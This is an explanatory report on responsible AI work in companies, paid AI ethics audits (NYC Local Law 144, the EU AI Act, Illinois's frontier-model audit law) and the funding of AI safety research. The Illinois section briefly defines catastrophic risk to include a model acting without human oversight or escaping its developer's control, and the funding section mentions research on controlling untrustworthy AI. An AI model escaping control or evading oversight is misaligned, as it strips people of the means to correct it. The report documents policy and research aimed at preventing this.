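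These changes in procedure do not show whether products became less harmful. An employee can usually say whether the company tests for bias, but not how many people its product harmed before and after the tests began. Raji and Buolamwini could report lower error rates after the *Gender Shades* audit because they retested the software. Almost none of the 161 studies include such measurements, partly because Deng and colleagues excluded studies without human participants, and retesting software requires none.

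### Training, time and staff

In more than 120 of the 161 papers, practitioners lacked expertise or training for the work, even when it was their assigned job. Many still lack training. In *Technostress in the Age of AI* (2026), 62 of 121 software professionals reported that their employer had formally trained them to use AI responsibly, while 55 had received no such training. This training was about using AI responsibly, which is a narrower subject than building it responsibly.

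More than 120 papers report that companies give responsible AI lower priority than other AI development. Practitioners say that managers assign engineers to the core model first, and that whoever checks the model for bias has to work within the product team's timetable and budget, so the check stays superficial. They also say that some colleagues then avoid the work because other projects have better resources, and that start-ups have even less capacity for it.

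The three-quarters figure can't be taken as a share of companies, because Deng and colleagues searched for abstracts with words such as "needs" and "challenges". Many of the interviewees also have jobs that depend on getting more resources, which gives them a reason to report a shortage. Their complaint is more convincing where they can explain what causes the shortage, as they do with the borrowed timetables and budgets.

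Practitioners persuade managers to pay for ethics work by pointing to the company's reputation or to future legal costs. In some companies, work on explainability gained support once customers asked for it. Regulation is especially effective in companies that already have strong legal departments, and even an upcoming law can lead a company to create posts and write policies.

Deng and colleagues worry that companies will respond to law with procedures alone. They compare responsible AI with the personnel departments that American firms built up after anti-discrimination law. The sociologist Lauren Edelman found that courts accepted those departments' procedures as evidence of good conduct even where employers had not changed how they treated people.

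### Persuading one product team at a time

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023) looks more closely at how workers without authority get things changed. Ali, Christin and colleagues contacted over 150 people and interviewed 25, of whom 21 worked or had worked on responsible AI at large companies. They also spent about 40 hours in 2022 at talks, conferences and webinars, but did not observe anyone at work inside a company. Many people declined an interview because of confidentiality agreements or on the advice of company lawyers. The sample may therefore lack people with the worst experiences, or contented people who saw no reason to risk speaking.

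Most interviewees found product teams friendly but could seldom require them to do anything, so they had to persuade one team after another to take their advice. Ali and colleagues call these workers "ethics entrepreneurs". One, whom they call Dave, would find out who had the most influence on a team and make sure that person attended when he presented his results. Another, whom they call Kate, hardly ever said "fairness" or "ethics" and offered to help engineers make a better product. Some ethics workers gave up on hostile or indifferent teams and spent their time on others. Whether anyone examined a product for harm could therefore depend on the temperament of its managers.

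Launch dates were the most common obstacle, because teams tended to ask for advice after they had trained a model, when a serious fix would mean a delay. Company targets were another obstacle. A doctoral student spent an internship looking for proof that a platform would lose more money by leaving its features alone than by slowing them down, but he never saw strong enough evidence. Engineers who agreed to measure fairness asked what score they had to reach, 80% or 85%, and often neither the law nor research specified one. Reorganisations, which gave the same student three bosses in three months, also broke up the relationships needed to persuade teams.

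To check their findings, Ali and colleagues also wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their own company. The sample is tiny and drawn from personal contacts, but the managers had no stake in making ethics teams look neglected.

Companies promote people for launches and progress on targets, so a worker who delays a product by raising a problem risks their own career, while the people spared the harm never know. Dave, one interviewee, left an employer because he expected to have to become a whistleblower with no protection. Interviewees thought the risk was greater for people from marginalised backgrounds, who were also more likely to feel they had to speak up, and many mentioned Timnit Gebru's exit from Google. Practitioners in *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026) describe similar "ethical fatigue".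 Women and members of racial minorities felt more strain when they had to represent inclusive views in teams of people unlike themselves. These are accounts of fear and exhaustion, and showing that ethics workers lose promotions would require personnel records.

A few interviewees worked under a more formal system, in which every product team filled in an impact assessment at the start and a committee reviewed sensitive uses. Stanford HAI's *Ethics Teams in Tech Are Stymied by Lack of Support* (2023) gives bail and sentencing as examples of such uses. If the review found that a product could treat some groups unfairly, the ethics team stayed involved until the end. Sanna Ali, the study's lead author, prefers this system even though teams may merely tick boxes, because an ethics worker with no formal authority "can simply be ignored".

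### How company habits shape the role

In *Owning Ethics*, Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) asked why ethics work in technology companies takes the forms it does. They interviewed 17 people at companies with more than 1,000 employees and a large presence in California, most of them team leaders or senior staff, and drew on their own fieldwork in the industry. They call these people "ethics owners" because, in company language, owning a project means being responsible for it.

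They trace the form that ethics work takes to three beliefs common in the industry. Meritocracy is the belief that the industry has hired the most capable people and can trust their judgement. It favours codes of conduct and training for engineers, and it leads to blaming individuals when something goes wrong. Technological solutionism is the belief that every problem has a technical answer. It favours checklists and software, which can leave a team thinking it has finished with ethics. Market fundamentalism limits both, because it requires ethics to pay for itself or at least cost little. One interviewee said that ethics "never makes you money but ethics can save you a lot of money".

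Kate's way of talking to engineers fits this account, but if ethics is a way to make better products, nobody has an argument against making a product that the company should not make. Several of Ali and colleagues' interviewees described cases where the right choice was to leave AI out of a feature.

Metcalf and colleagues warn of two dangers. A company may get used to small ethical failures, as NASA's engineers and managers got used to warning signs before the Challenger space shuttle disaster. Companies may also copy each other's blind spots. They study public scandals to avoid similar ones, but rarely talk about products they decided not to launch, so nobody learns from the decisions that went well. Outsiders who want to judge an ethics office's power also can't see the launches it blocked.

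The three beliefs are an interpretation of what 17 people said in the late 2010s, and companies outside Silicon Valley are also under pressure to make money. But the interpretation does explain why checklists and toolkits spread sooner than the authority to stop a launch.

### Where guidance and daily practice part

Much of the guidance on responsible AI tells developers to consult the people their systems will affect. In *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) compared this advice with what developers do. They read 56 documents from 29 organisations outside the private sector, surveyed 130 practitioners and interviewed ten of them. Most survey questions were about one system the respondent had worked on, which makes respondents less likely to report good intentions instead of what they did.

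| Step | What guidance asks for | What practitioners reported |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for consulting | Give affected people a say in decisions | 58% wanted to understand people's needs; 11% wanted to give affected people a say |
| Choice of people | Affected communities, especially those at risk | 58% involved typical users, 11% affected non-users and 4% the general public |
| Purpose of the system | Discuss it with the public | None of the ten interviewees had settled it together with users or affected non-users |
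| Timing | Let people take part in design | Mostly late, in tests of prototypes (42%) or usability (41%) |
| Use of the answers | Find and reduce risks, including discrimination | Eight of ten interviewees saw possible conflicts with commercial interests |
| After release | Let outsiders audit the system and report harm | Expert checks, mainly where the company had to comply with rules |

Developers of a program that ranks job applicants, for example, might ask employers what they would pay for and watch recruiters try out a prototype. Applicants are affected by the program but don't use it, and in most of these companies they would first encounter it when it ranked them. By then the developers would have fixed its purpose, and an applicant's complaint could change little more than details.

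Developers often fail to involve people they know their systems affect. Of those surveyed, 32% said their system affected people who did not use it, but only about a third as many involved such people. Ethics staff can seldom correct this. When Kallina and colleagues asked who decides whom to consult, 44% named the development team and 35% the legal team, but only 14% named someone responsible for ethics.

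Kallina and colleagues also tested whether developers consult a group more often when they expect the system to affect it, and found no significant difference. Only about 14 respondents had consulted affected non-users, so the test could easily have missed a real difference.

The sample has other weaknesses. Most respondents were men in the UK, and 99 of the 130 came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Prolific had no filter for AI practitioners, so the researchers used related skills and screening questions to find them. The people who answered were probably more interested in consultation than their colleagues, so ordinary practice is probably further from the guidance than these figures suggest.

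### What the workers do all day, and how little of it concerns catastrophe

None of these studies breaks down practitioners' working hours, but together they describe a job that includes testing for bias, explaining models, writing documentation and a great deal of diplomacy. One of Metcalf and colleagues' interviewees gave talks, ran workshops for people in similar posts, wrote conference papers and reviewed her company's products. She had also adapted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights into a guideline for turning away problematic clients.

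By 2026 the job could also include safety tests. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) describes four practitioners who worked at or with the same e-commerce platform. One was in charge of the platform's rules for red-teaming and reported the results to company leaders. Another judged how serious each reported failure was under company policy.

The 161 studies contain very little about such work. Deng and colleagues included "safety", "alignment" and "red team" among their search terms, yet they mention red-teaming only in passing. They cite the one study with red-teaming in its title as evidence about Danish practitioners and early checks for bias. Where they discuss safety, they usually mean the safety of patients, self-driving cars or chatbot users, and they do not discuss catastrophic risk.

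This is not because practitioners think safety is unimportant. Deng and colleagues found four surveys in which practitioners ranked their concerns. Privacy came first in all four, and safety and reliability ranked above fairness in two. In a 2022 survey, the public cared more about safety and privacy, while practitioners cared more about fairness. According to *From Values to Frameworks* (2026), the practitioners in that survey also rated responsible AI values as less important overall than the other groups did. But when a survey lists "safety" as one value among many, we can't tell whether respondents were thinking of a faulty medical device or a system that escapes human control.

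The gap has several possible causes. Safety researchers often publish outside peer-reviewed journals and conferences, as Juric and colleagues noted in 2020, and Deng and colleagues included only peer-reviewed work. Most of the studies they found cover systems that predict or classify rather than generative AI. Companies such as OpenAI have had separate teams for catastrophic risk, whose members might not appear in a study of responsible AI staff. Deng and colleagues call for research inside frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models.

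Two newer studies come closer. *Organization Matters* (2025) is based on interviews with red teamers from companies and universities about their methods and the kinds of harmful content they test for. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) draws on interviews from August and September 2025 with participants who included seven research scientists at frontier companies and four who had left such companies. The interviewers asked whether AI would come to automate AI research, how companies decide on deployment and which limits regulators should set. They asked for the researchers' expectations and opinions and did not ask how safety staff spend their days.

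## How consultancies, auditors and certifiers sell AI ethics

Companies can also buy AI ethics work from outsiders. In-house ethics staff mostly have to persuade product teams to listen, while an outside firm usually delivers something concrete, such as a policy, a training course, a test result or a certificate. Companies bought these voluntarily for years, but since 2023 a few laws have required some of them. Starting in 2028, Illinois will require audits that address catastrophic risk.

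### What is for sale

In 2021 Emre Kazim, a co-founder of the auditing start-up Holistic AI, told Tech Monitor that at one extreme clients wanted a presentation, an ethics strategy or a boost to their reputation, and at the other they let the auditor examine their data and algorithms. Companies also hired Holistic AI to check, before they bought a system, whether it did what the seller claimed and how it scored on standard measures of fairness.

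The large accounting and consulting firms, among them PwC and Deloitte, were already trying to dominate this market. They can enter it easily because they advise many of the same clients on tax and risk. Kazim expected smaller firms to compete through expertise in areas such as privacy or explaining a model's decisions. ORCAA, founded by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, specialises in auditing algorithms. Credo AI sells governance software that companies use to keep a register of their AI systems, their risks and the rules that apply to each.

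Certifiers audit organisations against standards such as ISO/IEC 42001, and the audited organisation pays. This international standard, published in December 2023, sets out how an organisation should assign responsibility for AI, assess its risks and effects on people, and check and correct its own work. The certificate is evidence that the organisation has a process for managing AI, not that any particular product is fair or safe. A company could hold one and still sell a hiring program that rejects too many qualified women, if it had followed its procedure for assessing that risk.

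Vendors' estimates of the size of this market deserve little trust, because vendors gain from a large number and can reach one by counting ordinary compliance software or security testing. The UK government estimated in 2024 that 524 firms there sold AI assurance (paid checks on AI systems or their developers) and that the business was worth about £1 billion. Only 84 of the firms were specialists, so even the £1 billion figure depends on how much of a general consultancy's work is counted as AI assurance.

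### Why companies bought ethics before the law required it

For *Constructing Commercial Data Ethics* (2020), Taylor and Dencik studied this market as it took shape between 2014 and 2019. They observed and interviewed people at technology firms, including mobile network operators and data analytics consultancies, and took part in conferences and policy meetings, mainly in Europe. They finished with a short series of interviews about data ethics with campaigners, an ethicist, company staff and a member of a company's ethics committee. The paper gives the number of these interviews as eight in one place and nine in another, but lists only seven people. Taylor and Dencik also drew on two larger projects with about 200 formal and informal interviews between them.

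Researchers found that ethics changed as it moved from universities into companies through consultants, advisory boards and assessment services. Advisers sold it as a competitive advantage and a way to keep consumers' trust. Accenture took its "universal principles" of data ethics from the ethics of medical research, where the duties fall mainly on the individual researcher. A data scientist can respect privacy and consent in every task while the employer uses the results for something harmful. Two organisations together turned Facebook users' data into material for targeting American voters in 2016, and staff at each claimed to have handled their own part properly.

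Companies tended to issue guidelines when their reputations were suffering and regulators might act. They also had to consider their own employees. Palantir is a data analytics company that works for police and intelligence agencies. Courtney Bowman, who helped run its privacy and civil liberties team, said the ethics process helped the company hire graduates who would otherwise have refused to work there. Bowman replied "I wouldn't characterise it as an explicit veto" when asked whether the team or the company's outside advisers could veto a project.

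Taylor and Dencik concluded that commercial data ethics helps companies avoid regulation, draws attention away from their business models and manages what staff and the public expect of them. In their view, real ethical reflection has to happen while someone is still free to choose differently. If the business model has already determined the decision, ethics can only justify it and limit the damage. They wanted regulators to make companies trustworthy, rather than have consultants persuade people to trust them.

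Their harshest claims about companies' motives come from campaigners and critics, who were guessing from outside. Bowman's account is better evidence because it came from someone with a strong incentive to make the process sound good. The fieldwork could not show whether companies would buy a better kind of ethics if a law required it.

### A bias audit in New York City

New York City was the first place in the world to require independent bias audits of commercial software. Its Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, forbids employers to use an automated tool to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

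The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) includes an invented example. An employer wants a program to read résumés and schedule interviews, so it asks the vendor for an audit. The vendor gives an auditor records that it has collected from several employers. For each group the auditor divides the number of people selected by the number who applied, which gives the selection rate, and then calculates:

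**Impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most selected group**

The auditor does this separately for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. Some of the city's figures are:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 1,390 | 667 | 48.0% | 1.00 |
| Women | 1,181 | 555 | 47.0% | 0.98 |
| White | 797 | 412 | 51.7% | 1.00 |
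| Black | 390 | 170 | 43.6% | 0.84 |
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.00 |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.81 |
| Native American women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.79 |

American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. In the city's example, only Native American women fall below 0.8. But they make up less than 2% of the applicants, and the city lets an auditor leave such a small group out of the ratios if the auditor gives a reason and still reports the group's numbers. There is a good statistical case for this, since the women's ratio would have been 0.90 if the program had selected just one more of the 17. But it also means that small groups can go unprotected at one employer after another.

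If a tool scores candidates instead of selecting them, the auditor works out what share of each group scored above the median for all candidates, and compares those shares in the same way. The city's second example is a program that scores people for "culture fit". In that example, 25% of Asian women scored above the median, against 75% in the highest-scoring groups, so the ratio for Asian women is 0.33.

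An employer could publish that 0.33 and keep using the program without breaking Local Law 144. The law requires no particular action after a bad result (NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, *Automated Employment Decision Tools*, 2023), although other anti-discrimination laws still apply.

### Who pays the auditor, and what the audit leaves out

The legal duty falls on the employer, but either the employer or the vendor can commission and pay for the audit. Several employers may rely on one audit of the same tool if those already using it have supplied their own data. The auditor must not have helped develop, distribute or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or vendor or have a significant financial interest in either. The city has no list of approved auditors.

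The law also leaves much of the method to auditors. As *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out, the auditor largely decides how to get access to the system, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The required arithmetic, though, is simple enough to automate. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe a program that does this, made by Eticas, the audit firm where both work. If software can produce the legal minimum, auditors have little reason to sell a more thorough audit to a client who only wants to comply.

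The minimum audit covers sex, race and ethnicity, but not age, disability or pregnancy. It does not test whether the people the program selects are better at the job than those it rejects, or examine what a recruiter does with the program's choices. The law does not cover programs that search a bank of résumés for people to invite, because those people have not applied for a specific position. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), written by practising auditors, sets out fuller criteria for these audits, based on the law's text and the auditors' experience, and argues that mathematical measures alone miss much of the harm bias can do.

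Even the arithmetic can mislead, because it compares groups at the median. That suits an employer that interviews the top half of applicants, but one with 1,000 applicants may interview 20, and the groups could differ far more among the top 20 than around the middle. Missing data can also distort the results. In the city's résumé example, the auditor left out 250 further applicants whose sex or race was not recorded. If 22 of them were Black applicants whom the program rejected, the ratio for Black applicants would drop from 0.84 to just under 0.80.

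In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected the 116 audits under the law that they could find up to early November 2024 and calculated how missing people might change the results. They found that many of the tools could have failed the four-fifths rule if those people had been included. Two of the six researchers worked for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns on discrimination, but the team published its data and code for anyone to check.

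### How many employers published an audit

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students checked 391 employers for audits about five months after enforcement began, searching as a job seeker might. They found audit reports from 18 of the employers, or about 5%, and notices to candidates from 13.

Nobody outside the companies can tell whether the 95% of employers for which no audit was found were breaking the law. Some may not have used such a tool. Others may have decided that the law did not cover theirs, since it applies only if the tool's output is the sole factor, counts for more than any other factor, or overrides other conclusions. An employer that gives the tool's score 40% of the weight and an interview 60% does not have to publish anything, even if a competitor using the same tool does. The term "null compliance" describes this situation, in which a missing audit does not show whether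 an employer obeyed the law.

Employers also have a financial reason not to publish. The fine is at most $1,500 a day for a violation, or $547,500 a year, while a published audit with bad numbers could help someone bring a much larger discrimination case. This may explain why the published results look so good. The students found 13 different reports containing 386 impact ratios, and Gerchick and colleagues note that 96% of those ratios were above 0.8. An employer with worse results could have kept them private or changed how it used the tool so that the law no longer applied.

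The later search by Gerchick and colleagues found audits for only about 2% of the 500 largest American companies by revenue. Audits were hard to find because employers posted them on obscure pages of their websites and the city kept no central collection. Some employers or auditors posted the new audit at the same web address as the previous year's, replacing it.

The city did little to find violators. The New York State Comptroller's office audited its enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies, according to AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics*. The Comptroller's office called the enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit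 of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) advised employers to prepare for closer scrutiny. Law firms sell that preparation, so have an interest in making enforcement sound imminent, but the city has promised to enforce the law more actively.

Local Law 144 created a market for auditors among employers who needed a particular calculation once a year, but it left other employers several lawful ways to avoid buying an audit. I think this bears out only half of Taylor and Dencik's hope for regulation, because a law with weak enforcement and no minimum standard can produce paperwork much like what companies produce voluntarily.

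### Preparing for the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act covers far more than hiring, and companies have been paying for help with it since before it came into force in August 2024. An adviser typically works out which of the client's systems the Act covers, what duties follow and which documents are missing.

The deadline that mattered most to many of these clients has moved. Programs that rank job applicants count as high-risk under the Act, along with many systems used in education, credit, policing and other fields. Their developers were to meet the main requirements by 2 August 2026. An amendment that took effect six days before that date postponed them by 16 months. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now runs as follows:

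- **Since February 2025:** bans on certain uses of AI, and a duty to promote staff knowledge of AI.
- **Since August 2025:** duties for developers of general-purpose models.
- **Since August 2026:** transparency rules, and enforcement of the rules already in effect.
- **Since 2 December 2026:** bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual deepfakes of people without their consent.
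- **From 2 December 2027:** requirements for high-risk systems that stand alone, such as hiring programs.
- **From 2 August 2028:** requirements for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices.

The European Commission proposed the delay partly because the European standards bodies had missed their August 2025 deadline for the technical standards that tell companies how to comply. Anyone selling help with the high-risk rules before then was therefore preparing clients for requirements whose technical details did not exist. Clients did not necessarily waste their money. White & Case advises clients in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* that the extension gives them longer but does not materially reduce the work. The amendment did weaken the case for buying staff training, because companies now have to take measures to support their staff's understanding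 of AI rather than ensure that it is sufficient.

The AI Act also creates less demand for outside auditors than its size suggests. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, developers of most stand-alone high-risk systems, including hiring programs, check their own compliance. They may hire a consultant to help but don't need outside approval. The developer of a hiring tool in Europe will have many more duties than a New York employer with a covered tool of the same kind, but only the employer needs an independent auditor, and only for one narrow calculation.

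### Audits for catastrophic risk in Illinois

In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of the companies that train the most capable AI models. California and New York already had laws on these companies' safety practices, but those laws did not require audits. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) says the law may mark a shift from requiring companies to disclose information to requiring someone else to verify it.

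Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies its audit requirement to "large frontier developers", which are companies with annual revenue above $500 million, counting affiliates, that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From 1 January 2028 each must hire an auditor every year. The Act defines the risk as a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The incident must involve a model that gives expert help with weapons of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control. Illinois uses the same legal device for these risks that New York City used for the very different task of comparing interview rates for men and women. The company hires an outsider to check it once a year and publishes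 a version of the result.

The Illinois auditor gets better access. The company must show the auditor everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of its public documents, though it can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can limit note-taking. The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied, how its internal controls work and where it has departed from the rules. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, violations such as making false statements or failing to follow its own safety framework can cost a company up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that.

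A clean audit will not mean that a model is safe. The law requires each company to write its own framework for catastrophic risk, and the auditor checks whether the company follows it. *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, calls this a relatively modest audit because it tests neither what a model can do nor whether the safeguards are good enough. The Center defends the choice because experts still disagree about how to measure safety, and it expects the law to help auditing expertise grow. That seems fair, but the audit also gives companies a reason to promise less, since it is easier to pass after promising "appropriate" safeguards than after promising to delay a release if a model fails a named test.

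### When the client pays

A client who chooses and pays the auditor can influence the result, without asking for anything improper, by deciding what the auditor examines. In January 2021 HireVue, which sells software for assessing job candidates from recorded interviews, announced the results of an audit by ORCAA and presented them as clearing its tools of bias. The researcher Alex Engler objected that HireVue had asked ORCAA to examine only one narrow use of its technology. On his account the fault lay in HireVue's summary, and ORCAA could have done its work well and still had its name used to support a claim it had not tested.

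The client can also hire someone else next year. Taylor and Dencik describe an outside panel with unusual freedom at DeepMind Health, a division of Google's AI company. Its members signed no confidentiality agreements and could pay outside researchers to investigate. They publicly questioned whether patients' data would stay out of reach of Google's parent company. The panel ended in 2018, when Google absorbed the division. Its freedom to speak did not save it, although the reorganisation alone may explain why it ended.

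New York City and Illinois both try to keep auditors independent by forbidding financial ties, and Illinois also forbids fees that depend on the result. These rules address crude bribery but not an auditor's hope of being hired again. That hope may matter more in Illinois, where so few companies are large enough to need this audit that losing one client could cost a specialist much of its income. The Illinois law also does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a big consulting firm could audit a developer that pays it far more for other advice.

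Kazim told Tech Monitor that auditors wanted a regulator to set objective standards, so that they could say whether a system had met them. Such standards would bring his company customers, but they would also make it harder for a client to shop around for a lenient auditor. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central public collection of audits that uses a standard format and preserves old audits. Outsiders could then compare auditors and notice one that never finds a problem.

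Neither of these stops the client from choosing its own auditor. A regulator could assign auditors itself and pay them from a charge on the companies. Illinois already has part of this system, since large developers will have to pay a share of the state agency's administrative costs from 2027. An auditor chosen by the agency would have less reason to please the developer, but would still be checking the developer against a framework that the developer wrote.

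## Who pays for AI safety research

Unlike auditors and certifiers, AI safety researchers outside the AI companies mostly have no clients, so they depend on gifts. Most of the money comes through Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker in San Francisco. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 funders whose grants for 2025 total about $566 million, including $409 million from Coefficient Giving.

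### From Musk's gift to Coefficient Giving

In January 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for research on keeping AI beneficial. At about the same time Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna gave the institute $1 million. Forbes India reports that their foundation put $30 million into OpenAI, then a non-profit, in 2017. That grant shows how hard it is to define AI safety funding, because the couple wanted AI to be safe but helped to build a company that now trains some of the most capable models.

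Coefficient recommends almost all of the couple's grants. It grew out of a partnership between their foundation, Good Ventures, and the charity evaluator GiveWell. It was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, when it changed its name as it began to take on more donors. According to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026), it directed over $1 billion in 2025 across all its causes, which include global health and farm animals. More than $200 million of that came from donors other than Good Ventures.

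AI was a small part of this until recently. Longterm Wiki, a machine-compiled reference site, puts the organisation's AI safety grants at roughly $46 million in 2023. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. Coefficient committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, and in September it expected to pass $1 billion for the year. The wiki and Coefficient probably count different grants, so the increase from 2023 to 2024 may be smaller than it looks, but the figures from 2024 onward are all counted the same way.

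Coefficient gives two reasons for the hurry. Its staff think that AI able to transform the economy may arrive within a few years. They also expect a wave of new donors and want the field to be ready for them.

### What the $409 million and the $1 billion include

Manifund, a website where donors finance projects, calculated its $409 million total by adding up the public grant lists of two Coefficient funds. The Navigating Transformative AI Fund lists 189 grants for 2025, worth $324.3 million. The other 43 grants, worth $85.0 million, come from a fund for global catastrophic risks, meaning events such as a pandemic that could do severe harm worldwide.

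Some of that $85 million has little to do with AI. Coefficient Giving's *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities* describes the fund as covering work that falls outside the dedicated AI and biosecurity funds. It pays for academic research, career changes and efforts to strengthen the effective altruism movement. A fellowship for someone who studies pandemics would fit, as would a conference for effective altruists interested mainly in malaria. But the fund also trains people who go on to work on AI safety, so excluding all of it would undercount the grants for AI. The listed AI grants for 2025 therefore total between $324 million and $409 million.

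The public lists are also incomplete. Manifund found that they omit Coefficient's largest AI safety grant, $160 million for Resolution, a new research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. The catastrophic-risk fund's listed total for 2025 also fell from $97 million to $85 million over two weeks in September 2026, apparently because Coefficient had redated or reclassified some grants.

The $1 billion that Coefficient allocated for 2026 is for AI. Manifund describes it as Coefficient's allocation to catastrophic risks, but Coefficient reports biosecurity separately, at more than $150 million by September. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) promises a separate $1 billion to global health charities.

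The $1 billion is also a total of commitments, many of which will take years to spend. Coefficient recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a laboratory that studies how to control untrustworthy AI systems, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. If Coefficient counts both grants in full in 2026, they add $138 million to that year's total but pay for only about $58 million of work a year.

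Coefficient has more money than its staff can give away. Luke Muehlhauser, its head of AI governance, was appealing for job applicants when he wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) that a new grantmaker would probably direct over $30 million in the first year. Without that hire, he wrote, the money usually sits in an account for another year. His colleague Hazell, in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (2026), thought that perhaps 30 to 60 people in the world did this work.

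A commenter who sometimes evaluates grants for another fund was puzzled, and named five safety organisations that could make good use of an extra $10 million. Muehlhauser replied that some organisations want money from other donors to avoid depending on Coefficient, some could spend more but not well enough to meet its standard, and others are waiting in its queue. He added that his team now spends much of its time looking for founders for new organisations, which takes far more work per dollar than answering applications. The shortage of staff therefore results partly from how Coefficient chooses to give, and a donor that only added to existing groups' funding could spend faster.

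### The OpenAI Foundation: pledged, approved and paid

The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, is much richer than Coefficient but has so far given much less to AI safety. Its announcements mix pledges, commitments and payments. A pledge is a promise to spend money on a cause, usually made before there are recipients. A commitment is a grant the donor has approved, and a payment is money the recipient has received.

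| Sum | Amount | Date |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI shares and rights to shares | About $167 billion | End of 2025 |
| Pledge for AI resilience and curing diseases | $25 billion, no deadline | October 2025 |
| Planned spending over a year, four programmes | At least $1 billion | March 2026 |
| AI resilience grants close to approval | Over $130 million | June 2026 |
| Grants approved, all programmes | $1 billion | Eight months to early December 2026 |
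| Grants paid, all programmes | Several hundred million dollars | Same eight months |

The value of the shares comes from a tax filing reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), gives the totals for approvals and payments. According to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026), the $25 billion pledge had no time frame.

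The foundation gave little to AI safety before 2026. In 2024 it gave away $7.6 million, including $1 million for an AI safety fund and $950,000 for safety research at the University of California, Berkeley, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). In 2025 it gave about $41 million, nearly all of it to 208 community organisations, and Manifund counts none of that as AI safety funding.

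Since then safety has been part of a programme called AI resilience. Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI* lists its four areas as defence against engineered pandemics, the security of critical computer systems, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. Work on pandemics and cyberattacks can count as AI safety if the aim is to stop people misusing AI. Research on how teenagers use chatbots is closer to AI ethics. The foundation had not published a list of the grants by 1 November, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the $130 million went to each area.

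Critics also think the foundation is slow. *USD1 billion is not enough*, a post on an effective altruism forum, argues that a charity expecting superintelligence soon should plan to spend everything quickly. The $1 billion approved in 2026 is about 0.6% of the foundation's holdings. By November, the foundation had named only three people working on AI resilience. A team that small could not sensibly vet billions of dollars in proposals, but the foundation could have hired more people sooner.

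### Smaller donors and pooled funds

Longview Philanthropy mostly advises rich donors and recommends grants for them to make, so much of the money it directs is other people's. It directed over $60 million to AI safety in 2025, more than twice as much as in 2024. Its larger figure of $75 million covers all causes.

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has funded the Survival and Flourishing Fund since 2019. By the fund's own count, its gifts and grants came to $33 million in 2023, $41 million in 2024, $35 million in 2025 and $64 million in 2026. Part-time recommenders (twelve in 2026) assess applications and propose grants, and the donors decide what to pay. About 40 other people each have a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 for urgent grants, which they can approve without waiting for the main round.

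The fund had expected to distribute between $14 million and $28 million in its main 2026 round, but it recommended $63 million because Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a donor and supplied $29 million. Published recommendations can still change before they are paid. The fund reduced the total by about $1.4 million within two weeks, and it withdrew one recommendation after objecting to the recipient's public statements. The chief executive of the company that runs the process admitted that it had caused confusion and that some applications recommended by evaluators had gone unfunded.

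Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, put $10 million into 27 AI safety projects in 2025. It closed three more calls for proposals between May and August 2026 but had not named any winners by November. Most of its AI money goes to other things, including work that makes AI more capable.

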